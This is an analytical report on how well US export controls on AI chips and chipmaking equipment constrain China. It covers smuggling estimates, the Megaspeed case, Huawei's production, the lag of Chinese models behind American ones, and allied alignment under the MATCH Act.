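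Epoch AI's overall range is also narrower than its evidence justifies. Its estimate from known cases runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million, and its estimate from sellers runs from 230,000 to 2.3 million. It averaged random draws from the two, which produced a low end of 290,000, higher than that of either estimate. Averaging justifies a narrower range when the estimates' errors are independent, but these may not be, because the two sets of evidence may partly describe the same chips. A total of around 200,000 is therefore more plausible than the overall range suggests.

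The range matters most as a share of China's total AI computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 from legal imports and its own factories.

| Diverted chips (H100-equivalents) | China's total | Diverted share |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19% |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35% |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% |

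CNAS estimated that smuggled chips provided between 1% and 40% of the computing power China acquired in 2024 for training models. This range is so wide that smuggling could hardly matter to a judgment of the controls, or could matter more than anything in the rules themselves.

These estimates stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI declined to guess how smuggling would change in 2026 because investigators had broken up several large smuggling operations and the US government had loosened the rules on legal sales. Either change could reduce smuggling.

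The estimates also leave out Ascend dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC through the design firm Sophgo. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, put the number at "millions" in a letter quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. Analysts who count these dies as Chinese production understate how much of China's computing power came from getting around the controls.

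### Megaspeed and what officials know

The US government should have its best chance of counting diverted chips at Megaspeed, which it has been investigating since 2024. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice have confirmed the main dates. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. By 11 November 2026, there were no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

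Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but that Nvidia's inspection of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI counted the missing 50,000 as an allegation of diversion, though its model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China, as they could have been in storage. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips were there (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they held no Megaspeed hardware.

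Stanciuc also relays Bloomberg's finding that when Nvidia told US officials how many chips had been sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, its count was 50,000 too low. That is about the size of the gap in the inspection, but the two may not involve the same chips. Either way, officials who relied on Nvidia's figures would have started from too low a total.

Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 processors into Malaysia in November 2025, five months after Nvidia's ban, according to trade records that Stanciuc describes. The records do not identify the supplier, so they cannot show that Nvidia broke its own ban. McGuire suggests the chips may have come from other Nvidia customers.

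The claim that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China remains unproven. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found restricted chips at a Chinese data center linked to Alice Huang and traced one GB300 rack to the server maker Gigabyte. One rack is good evidence that a controlled product reached China, but it is almost no help in estimating how many did. Megaspeed told the Associated Press that it ran a legitimate business and that no verifiable evidence supported the claims against it, according to *US says Megaspeed chip inquiry began after suspicious activity in 2024* (News Made Clear, 2026).

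Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, twice in the first week of December 2026, partly because of his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang. In a closed House interview lasting more than 11 hours, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' count in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). Those totals cover every subject, so they do not show how often he lacked an answer about chips.

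On 3 December Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, and that the losses happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer makers. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to any customer that was diverting them. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). A Justice Department official said that day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

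Senators asked repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire describes the answers as evasive. They also did not learn how many Nvidia chips had reached China or Chinese shell companies. McGuire argues that investigators now need to work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centers.

The government may know more than it has published, since prosecutors rarely release evidence during an investigation. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials told the company. Senators also expect to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 17 December.

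### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Megaspeed's purchases could have given China a great deal of computing power even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia. McGuire, citing the New York Times, notes that the Chinese company Alibaba had committed to be Megaspeed's main customer. Renting computing power abroad to Chinese companies was generally legal until the November 2026 rule restricted large-scale rental. An audit that found all 136,000 processors in place would have cleared Megaspeed of smuggling even if Chinese developers were using all of them.

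Export counts do not include the processors that Chinese companies rent from cloud providers. The relevant measure is computing time, since a Chinese company that rents 10,000 processors for half a year uses as much as one that owns 5,000 for a full year. Cloud providers know how much they sell and to whom, at least by account name, but they do not publish this information.

The estimates are correspondingly poor. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. It starts from the roughly 16 million that large US cloud providers own and subtracts what US AI companies rent, so the upper bound is closer to what China could conceivably rent than to a forecast.

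The amount of computing China rents is more uncertain than the amount it gets from smuggled chips. Adding 670,000 rented H100-equivalents to China's supply lowers the central estimate of the smuggled share from 35% to 26%, and adding 9 million lowers it to 6%. ChinaTalk includes rented computing in its estimate that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Readers therefore can't interpret a claim that smuggling provides "a third of China's computing" without knowing whether the total includes rental.

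The new license requirement could improve the data, since exporters will have to tell BIS about large data centers that serve Chinese customers. But outsiders will not see the applications, and rental below the threshold will remain uncounted.

### What inspections and location checks can see

BIS made about 1,500 end-use checks (visits to buyers) worldwide in fiscal 2023, but no public figure shows how many involved AI chips.

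An inspector can see only whether goods are in the right place on the day of the visit. The June 2025 visit to Megaspeed took place five months before the company imported the 17,544 GB300s, so even a perfect inspection could not have found them. The two departments did not disclose whether agents counted processors or visited the Malaysian data centers.

Because BIS picks risky shipments to check, its results cannot show how common diversion is. If inspectors instead visited 300 randomly chosen shipments of AI chips and found 15 missing, they could estimate that buyers had diverted about 5% of shipments, give or take 2.5 percentage points. Even a few hundred such visits would take up much of BIS's current capacity, and they would cover only shipments BIS knew about.

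Location verification would replace some visits with a signal from the chip. Senator Cotton's Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. Licensed exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it. The House's annual defense bill reportedly included a version of the act by 8 December 2026.

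One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A server in Singapore sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,000 kilometers (10 × 200 ÷ 2). That would rule out Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow network can make a nearby chip seem too far away, so the method produces some false alarms, but a chip can't seem closer than it is as long as the key stays secret.

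If most chips reported their locations, BIS could count each week how many were where they should be, and would no longer have to guess a detection rate. Chips that stopped reporting would be harder to interpret, because some would have broken down and some owners keep their systems off the internet for security. If 3% of chips stopped reporting, anywhere from none to all of that 3% could have been diverted.

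Nvidia already has such a tool, Fleet Intelligence, but Jensen Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept it, Mollman and Feldman reported. If the buyers likely to divert chips are the ones who refuse it, voluntary use would make diversion look rarer than it is. A legal requirement would reduce that problem but could push foreign buyers toward other suppliers. China's government has already cited American proposals for tracking chips as a reason to distrust the H20.

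Nvidia has also argued that building hidden controls into chips would give hackers a way in. This objection is stronger against a remote "kill switch" than against a check that only reports location, though any added function needs protection. More basically, the requirement would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that may already be in China. It also would not measure remote rental, since a chip in Malaysia would report the correct location whoever was using it.

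## How much have the controls held back China's chipmaking and AI?

Huawei makes more AI chips than any other Chinese company, but its 2026 output will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI. China's best AI models are only months behind American ones. The controls therefore look more effective when judged by chip output than by model quality, but neither comparison shows how much of the gap the controls caused.

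### Transistor density

Chipmakers name each generation of their technology after a length in nanometers, but the names no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip, so the number of transistors per square millimeter is more informative. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Huawei gives 155 million for its own 2025 phone chips, so the size of the gap depends partly on whose figures are used and which circuits they cover.

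Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print its finest patterns in several passes with DUV immersion machines. Epoch AI expects this method to get SMIC no further than the equivalent of five-nanometer chips before 2030, by which time TSMC plans to be making 1.4-nanometer chips. In its forecast, Epoch AI assumes that China will not have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

Huawei is trying to get around the limit by stacking one layer of transistors on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports 54% more transistors per unit of area and 41% lower power use for its 2026 phone chip. AI chips are larger and run much hotter, and Huawei does not plan to use the technique in them until 2030. An evaluator who tracked only the size of the smallest printed features would miss this progress.

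### Yield, and how analysts estimate output

SMIC does not publish its yields, so outsiders have to infer them. Yield depends partly on the size of the die (a single piece of silicon), because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of a phone chip's 137-square-millimeter dies work and defects fall at random, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would work (yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × area)).

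At the same defect rate, about 18% of the 665-square-millimeter dies in Huawei's older Ascend 910C would work, compared with about 35% of the 400-square-millimeter dies in the new Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei chose smaller dies. The actual share of usable dies may be higher, since a designer can switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

Analysts multiply the yield by the number of wafers (the silicon discs on which factories print chips) and the number of dies on each wafer. In this example, the wafer count is invented, and the 80% packaging yield comes from Epoch AI's model.

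- Wafers: 5,000 a month × 12 months = 60,000
- Dies: 60,000 × 140 per wafer = 8.4 million
- Working dies: 8.4 million × 35% = 2.94 million
- Finished chips: 2.94 million ÷ 2 dies per chip × 80% = about 1.18 million

An error in any one factor changes the result in the same proportion. If the yield is 25% rather than 35%, output falls to 840,000. Errors in several factors multiply. If wafers, dies per wafer and yield are all 20% lower than assumed, output is about 600,000, and if all three are 20% higher, it is about 2 million. A mistake about die size has a larger effect because it changes both dies per wafer and yield. If the die is 20% larger than analysts think, output is about a third lower.

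SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware. Most Ascend wafers that SMIC starts in 2026 will therefore become chips in 2027.

The example also suggests that something other than wafers limits Huawei most. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively put SMIC's capacity for seven-nanometer and finer chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, twelve times the number in the example. But SMIC also has to use that capacity to make phone chips and to supply Huawei's competitors.

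### How many AI chips Huawei makes

In June 2025, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei's "production capacity" for Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000" (*Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*). He also warned against "a false sense of security" (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Later estimates for the same year are four times as high. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025) also includes a forecast for 2026. The same month, RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* relayed a Bloomberg report on Huawei's plans.

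| Source | Date | Output in 2025 | Output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | June 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | No figure |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | 805,000 | About 300,000 |
| Huawei's plan, from RCR Wireless | September 2025 | No figure | 600,000 of the 910C alone |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Much of the disagreement about 2025 may come from whether to count the dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC. Kessler's "production capacity" may exclude them. SemiAnalysis included them and put the stockpile at more than 2.9 million dies, according to The Decoder, enough for up to 1.4 million chips at two dies each. Kessler's figure may have been a reasonable estimate of how many chips China can make itself, which is what someone evaluating the equipment controls needs to know, but it was far too low as an estimate of how many AI chips Chinese customers would get.

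Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis figures in its own model, so the close agreement between the two is weaker support than it looks. Huawei makes only part of China's AI chips. Its competitor Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

Chip counts also overstate Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Epoch AI converts Huawei's 1.5 million chips into 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 5.9 million into 23 million. Huawei tries to compensate by linking up to 8,192 chips in one system, but it has not published the figures outsiders need to judge how well such a system works.

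### High-bandwidth memory

SemiAnalysis expected a shortage of HBM to cut Huawei's output to about 300,000 chips in 2026 unless smuggling or Chinese production filled the gap. Epoch AI's estimate for the year is five times that, largely because Huawei designed a chip that doesn't use HBM.

| Memory in Huawei's 2026 chips | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory without HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
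| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

These figures are medians from a model, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate "highly speculative". It inferred the amount from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

The chip without HBM, the Ascend 950PR, moves data to and from memory at half the speed of the older 910C. A company with plenty of HBM would have little reason to accept the lower speed, so the design is good evidence that the December 2024 memory control has had an effect. The evidence is not conclusive, because Nvidia sells a chip for similar work with the same memory speed as the 950PR.

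The control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took a long time to show an effect because Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, before it came into force. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its share in 2026. Huawei's output was still growing at the end of 2025, so someone evaluating the control then could have concluded that it had failed.

China's progress from here depends largely on CXMT. SemiAnalysis expects it to raise HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. China would have much more memory by then, but Nvidia's chips would be even further ahead.

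### Chipmaking equipment from Chinese suppliers

Chinese toolmakers supplied 13.6% of the country's chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (Khalid, 2026). To reach the 2025 target of about 50%, they would have had to nearly quadruple their share in a year.

The share is a poor measure of what Chinese toolmakers can do, because it could jump once Chinese factories stop stockpiling foreign machines, even if the toolmakers make no technical progress.

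The average also hides large differences between types of tool. ChinaTalk judged in 2026 that Chinese etching and deposition tools were at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they might process fewer wafers an hour and Chinese companies could not quickly build enough of them. It found no comparable ability in lithography. A factory needs every type of tool, so China could supply most of its own equipment by value and still need ASML's machines to make advanced chips.

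### China's share of the world's computing power

Estimates of China's share range from less than 4% to about an eighth, mostly because they count different things.

| What the estimate counts | China's share |
|---|---|
| AI chips by designer, late 2025 (American Action Forum) | Less than 4% |
| Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Just over 5% |
| Computing power that has ended up in China since 2022, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | About 10% |
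| Computing power China can use, with smuggled and rented chips (ChinaTalk) | About an eighth |

The American Action Forum's 96% figure is the share of the world's computing power that comes from chips designed by US firms, though the Forum presents it as the share those firms control. An Nvidia chip in a Shanghai data center therefore counts as American. Estimates of the computing power China has or can use are more relevant to evaluating the controls.

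All these numbers may be too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers have verified. Individual sites are easier to check. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The share of AI computing power that Chinese companies own has fallen over time, but China could still be adding chips quickly. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, if China's purchases doubled each year, a 10% share of new computing power would fall to 8% after one year.

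The fall is also partly due to American cloud companies spending far more than anyone else. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. They might therefore have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even in an open market.

Chinese companies' own accounts also suggest that chips are scarce. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers failed to get a training run to finish. DeepSeek's problem was the quality of the chips and software, which chip counts don't measure. Companies' public statements about shortages call for some caution, because the companies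 may be hoping for subsidies or looser US rules.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's index of general capability, and the best Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has varied between four and 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar lag of about eight months when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of only two months. CAISI (2026) chose its tests before seeing the results, and some of them were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained its model on those questions. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but Epoch AI's average gives its result some independent support.

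CAISI, which estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulty together, scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 at 800. At those scores, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time. This gap is hard to see on easier tests. Both models scored 96% on one mathematics competition, but on a private programming test GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%.

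For the same reason, small percentage gaps can mislead. Caixin Global (2026) reported a Stanford University finding that the best Chinese model was 2.7% behind the best American one. In October, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격* (Park, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, was three points behind the leader on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When most models do well on a test, a few points can represent many months of progress.

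Observers also draw hasty conclusions from single model releases. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited the model's win over the best American models in a comparison of web design code. A week later, British and American government testers found it well behind on cyberattack tasks. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

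A lag of several months does not show that the controls failed, because without them the lag might have been two months, or Chinese models might have been ahead. Most of China's notable models relied on foreign chips, so their performance is weak evidence of what China could do with only its own chips.

Chinese developers can also train their models on the answers of stronger American ones, a method called distillation, without matching the computing power behind them. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and The Decoder wrote that Kimi K3's weak cyber results fit that accusation. If he is right, part of Kimi K3's performance depends on American computing power, and stricter chip controls would not have prevented the distillation.

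Training the best model is also only one use of computing power. A country with few chips can concentrate them on a single training run and still be unable to serve many users or run many experiments. A shortage of chips can also push developers to use computing power more efficiently. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

These arguments should not be used to excuse every result. The case that the controls have failed would be much stronger if Chinese developers kept the lag at a few months using mainly Chinese chips. Huawei's HBM stockpile is running out, so 2027 should be a better test than any year so far, unless licensed H200 sales or rented computing make up for the resulting chip shortage.

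### Military effect

Most public evidence about China's military concerns what it wants and buys. The researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both defense and attack. Court cases and purchase records show that military institutions have obtained some controlled technology, but not which projects the controls delayed or stopped.

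The best public measurements of a capability with military uses come from tests of commercial models. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

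Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which the testers took to mean that it could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own. The controls have not kept this capability out of China, though they may have delayed it. The lag seems to be shrinking. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that UK AISI found open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks in 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The open-weight models UK AISI tested in 2026 were Chinese.

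These tests cannot show whether the Chinese military uses such models or has enough chips to run them. Intelligence agencies may know more, but they have good reason to keep it secret. If they published a list of weapons programs short of chips, China would learn how closely they were watching and which shortages to fix first.

### Did the controls speed up substitution?

Khalid argues that the controls led China to invest more in its own industry, citing a May 2026 CSIS assessment that China responded to every tightening with more state investment. The timing is suggestive, but it would look the same if the controls and Chinese subsidies had both been growing every year for separate reasons.

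The argument is more convincing for AI chips than for equipment, because the controls directly removed Huawei's main competitor. Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI computing power before the controls, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's chief executive later said the company's share in China had "dropped to zero", Tom's Hardware reported. Chinese developers who would have bought from Nvidia now have to make Huawei's chips work, and the problems they find help Huawei improve its software.

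The opposing argument is that Beijing would have favored Chinese chips anyway, in line with its 2014 plan. The Congressional Research Service reported that in 2025 Beijing effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US rules. The think tank IFP expects Beijing to keep creating demand for Huawei in this way whatever Washington allows, but argues that Huawei cannot meet that demand because of the equipment controls. Chip controls may therefore have given Huawei customers while equipment and memory controls kept it from supplying them.

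Comparing controlled with uncontrolled tools could help separate the two explanations. If the controls drive substitution, Chinese toolmakers should have gained more ground in controlled tools, starting when the controls began. If state policy drives it, they should have gained ground in both. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk provide enough information for a rough comparison.

| Type of tool | Under US control? | Chinese alternatives |
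|---|---|---|
| Hybrid bonders, which join stacked dies | No | Naura unveiled one in March 2026 |
| Polishing tools for stacked dies | No | Hwatsing is becoming a national champion |
| Etching and deposition | Yes, for advanced chips | At or near the required level |
| Lithography | Yes, for the most capable machines | Far from the required level |

Chinese companies are developing their own bonders and polishing tools, even though China can still import such equipment. This supports the view that state policy would have led China to replace foreign tools even without export controls. But fear of future controls could also lead companies to replace imports, as it did at YMTC in 2019.

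Chinese factories have also kept buying foreign bonders. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. That suggests many factories still prefer foreign tools when they can get them, and that a control on bonders would push some factories toward Chinese suppliers. Epoch AI warns that Besi's sales are a noisy signal, and some customers may have been stockpiling.

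A simple comparison of controlled and uncontrolled tools can mislead because governments tend to control the tools China cannot make, since blocking a tool that China already makes achieves little. Lithography, for example, is under some of the tightest controls and has the weakest Chinese alternatives, but the controls are not the reason China finds it difficult. A fair test would compare how much Chinese suppliers' share changed for controlled and uncontrolled tools. Suppose it rose from 10% to 25% for controlled tools and from 20% to 30% for uncontrolled ones. The estimated effect of the controls would be 5 percentage points (15 − 10). That estimate would be too low if fear of future controls had also raised the share for uncontrolled tools.

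No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this test on Chinese toolmakers' sales. Bonnet and colleagues compared controlled with uncontrolled goods, but measured foreign exports to China rather than Chinese production. Epoch AI instead identifies the parts and machines that limit Huawei's output. It makes a good case that the memory and lithography controls hold Huawei back today, but does not estimate how strong Huawei would have been if Chinese customers could have kept buying from Nvidia.

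Licensed sales of the H200 could provide some of the missing evidence on how much the controls helped Huawei grow. If Chinese companies buy it freely and order fewer of Huawei's Ascend chips, the controls were probably responsible for part of that growth. If Beijing stops them from buying it, Huawei would probably have gained many of those customers even without the controls.

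## How can the alignment of allied countries be measured?

Access to lithography machines, which come from the Netherlands and Japan, is one of the main limits on Chinese chipmaking. How well that limit holds depends on alignment, the degree to which Dutch and Japanese controls have the same practical effect as American ones. A government can restrict the same machines as the United States but still let its companies repair the ones China already owns, or it can require a license but approve every application. Alignment is therefore easier to judge in seven parts than as a single yes or no.

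| Part | What to check | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Whether the government has the power to impose the control | It may never use the power |
| Items covered | Which machines need a license | A small difference in a technical limit can leave out a whole model |
| Destinations and named buyers | Whether the rule covers all of China, certain companies, or both | A company can buy through an affiliate that is not on the list |
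| Licensing policy | Whether officials refuse applications | A license that officials always grant stops nothing |
| Servicing and spare parts | Whether suppliers may install, repair and update machines | A ban on new sales leaves old machines running |
| Components | Whether Chinese toolmakers can buy parts for machines of their own | A rule on finished machines may not mention the parts |
| Enforcement | Whether officials inspect buyers and punish violations | Few governments publish enough to tell |

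Outsiders can check the first three parts mostly from published laws and control lists. Checking the other four depends increasingly on license decisions, company records and inspections that governments keep confidential.

### Legal powers and what governments do with them

The best public source on legal authority is CSIS's 2025 survey, *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. It found that allied governments can generally restrict chipmaking equipment that is not on any international control list. The Netherlands issued its June 2023 rule on advanced chipmaking equipment under Article 9 of the EU's export control regulation, which lets a member state act alone for reasons of public security. Japan restricted 23 types of equipment the same year under a foreign trade law from 1949.

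Both countries therefore had the power they needed in October 2022, when the United States issued its rules. They announced their plans in March 2023, and the rules took effect in July in Japan and in September in the Netherlands. According to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, most of it from Japan and the Netherlands, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. A legal survey in late 2022 would have correctly rated both governments as able to act, but Chinese factories could still stockpile equipment for most of a year before the rules took effect.

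Allies' powers to restrict specific buyers are weaker. EU members have no counterpart to the US Entity List and must use sanctions law to restrict a particular company. Japan has an end-user list, but it covers only organizations involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. As of the survey, no ally had publicly restricted Chinese AI and chip companies the way the United States has.

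US and allied controls on servicing differ partly because the governments interpret similar laws differently. All the allies in the survey can control services that support weapons of mass destruction, and the US rule on services traditionally covered only these. In October 2022 BIS announced that helping China make advanced chips "could involve" support for such weapons, so it required Americans to get a license for the work. The allies do not read their own laws this way. Someone who compared only the statutes could conclude that the two sides matched, even though a Dutch engineer can do work in a Chinese factory that an American would need a license to do.

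Looking only at export control law can also make an ally seem less aligned than it is, because other rules can have much the same effect as an American export control. South Korea has used a law on industrial secrets to stop companies from transferring technology to China, and Taiwan restricts its citizens' work for Chinese chipmakers through rules outside its export control system.

A rule can also be in force and still achieve little. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licenses for certain chemicals, such as hydrogen fluoride, bound for South Korea. Japanese companies moved production of the chemicals to their subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. The move was legal, so stricter enforcement would not have prevented it. Japan would have needed a rule that covers goods made abroad, like the American foreign direct product rule, and no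 ally has a meaningful equivalent.

CSIS concludes that allied controls fall short because of limited willingness and enforcement capacity, as well as a lack of legal authority. Enforcement is the hardest part to compare because the American benchmark is itself imperfect, as BIS's missed end-use checks show. An evaluator who compared Dutch practice with American rules would judge the Dutch too harshly. A fair evaluation would compare what each government does about violations, but neither publishes enough information to do this with confidence.

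### How the United States judges equivalence now

BIS already has to decide whether allied countries' controls are good enough. In December 2024 it extended its foreign direct product rule to cover foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American chip. A chip counts as American if its maker used American machines, so CSIS concludes that effectively every chip in the world counts. BIS exempted certain allied countries from the extension, most importantly the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls. It did not exempt South Korea, but could do so later if South Korea adopts controls equivalent to the American ones.

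Equivalence cannot have required the allies' controls to match US controls in every part. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the reported deal with the Netherlands and Japan would not restrict what Dutch and Japanese citizens do to support advanced chipmaking in China. He said it would also include nothing like the Entity List and no controls aimed specifically at China's production of its own chipmaking equipment. Two years later, after the exemption, CSIS used his testimony to summarize how the two countries' controls were weaker.

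The most likely explanation is that BIS gave most weight to the lists of controlled machines, where the two countries had moved closest to the American position. It may also have wanted to reward them for acting at all, or to avoid a dispute with governments whose cooperation it needed. An exemption reflects all of these considerations, so it is poor evidence of how well an ally's controls work, and a count of exempt countries would measure American decisions more than allied ones.

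### The MATCH Act and its status

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) would replace this discretion with a written test, deadlines and a penalty. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The bill included the MATCH Act and could reach a House vote that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

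*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had signed off on the measure a week earlier, which allowed lawmakers to include it in the defense bill. It could still be removed. In 2025, a lobbying effort led by Nvidia and backed by the White House got a different export control measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the previous defense bill.

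Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defense bill's version of the MATCH Act was softer than the original but would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy today. The original, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), was introduced on 13 April. Its terms show how such a test would work, though the deadlines and standards in the December bill may differ.

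### The Senate bill's test, step by step

The Commerce and State Departments would have 60 days to list the equipment and factories that matter. A machine would belong on the list unless China or another country of concern makes a version that is both plentiful and good enough. It is plentiful if there is enough to meet 75% of demand from all the countries of concern. It is good enough if an advanced chipmaker elsewhere would be at least as willing to use it as the market leader's tool, considering cost, speed, reliability and precision.

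Suppose those countries want 200 etching tools a year and Chinese companies make 160. Chinese output meets 80% of demand, so the tools are plentiful, but they stay on the list if a company such as TSMC would still choose the foreign version. This is a sensible test of foreign availability, but Chinese stockpiling inflates demand, which makes it harder for Chinese output to reach the 75% threshold. The bill also lists some machines regardless of the test, including all DUV immersion lithography machines.

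The factories include every plant where a Chinese company makes advanced chips. They also include any facility, even one that makes only older chips, that belongs to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT, YMTC or a Chinese toolmaker, and the facilities of those companies' affiliates and research partners.

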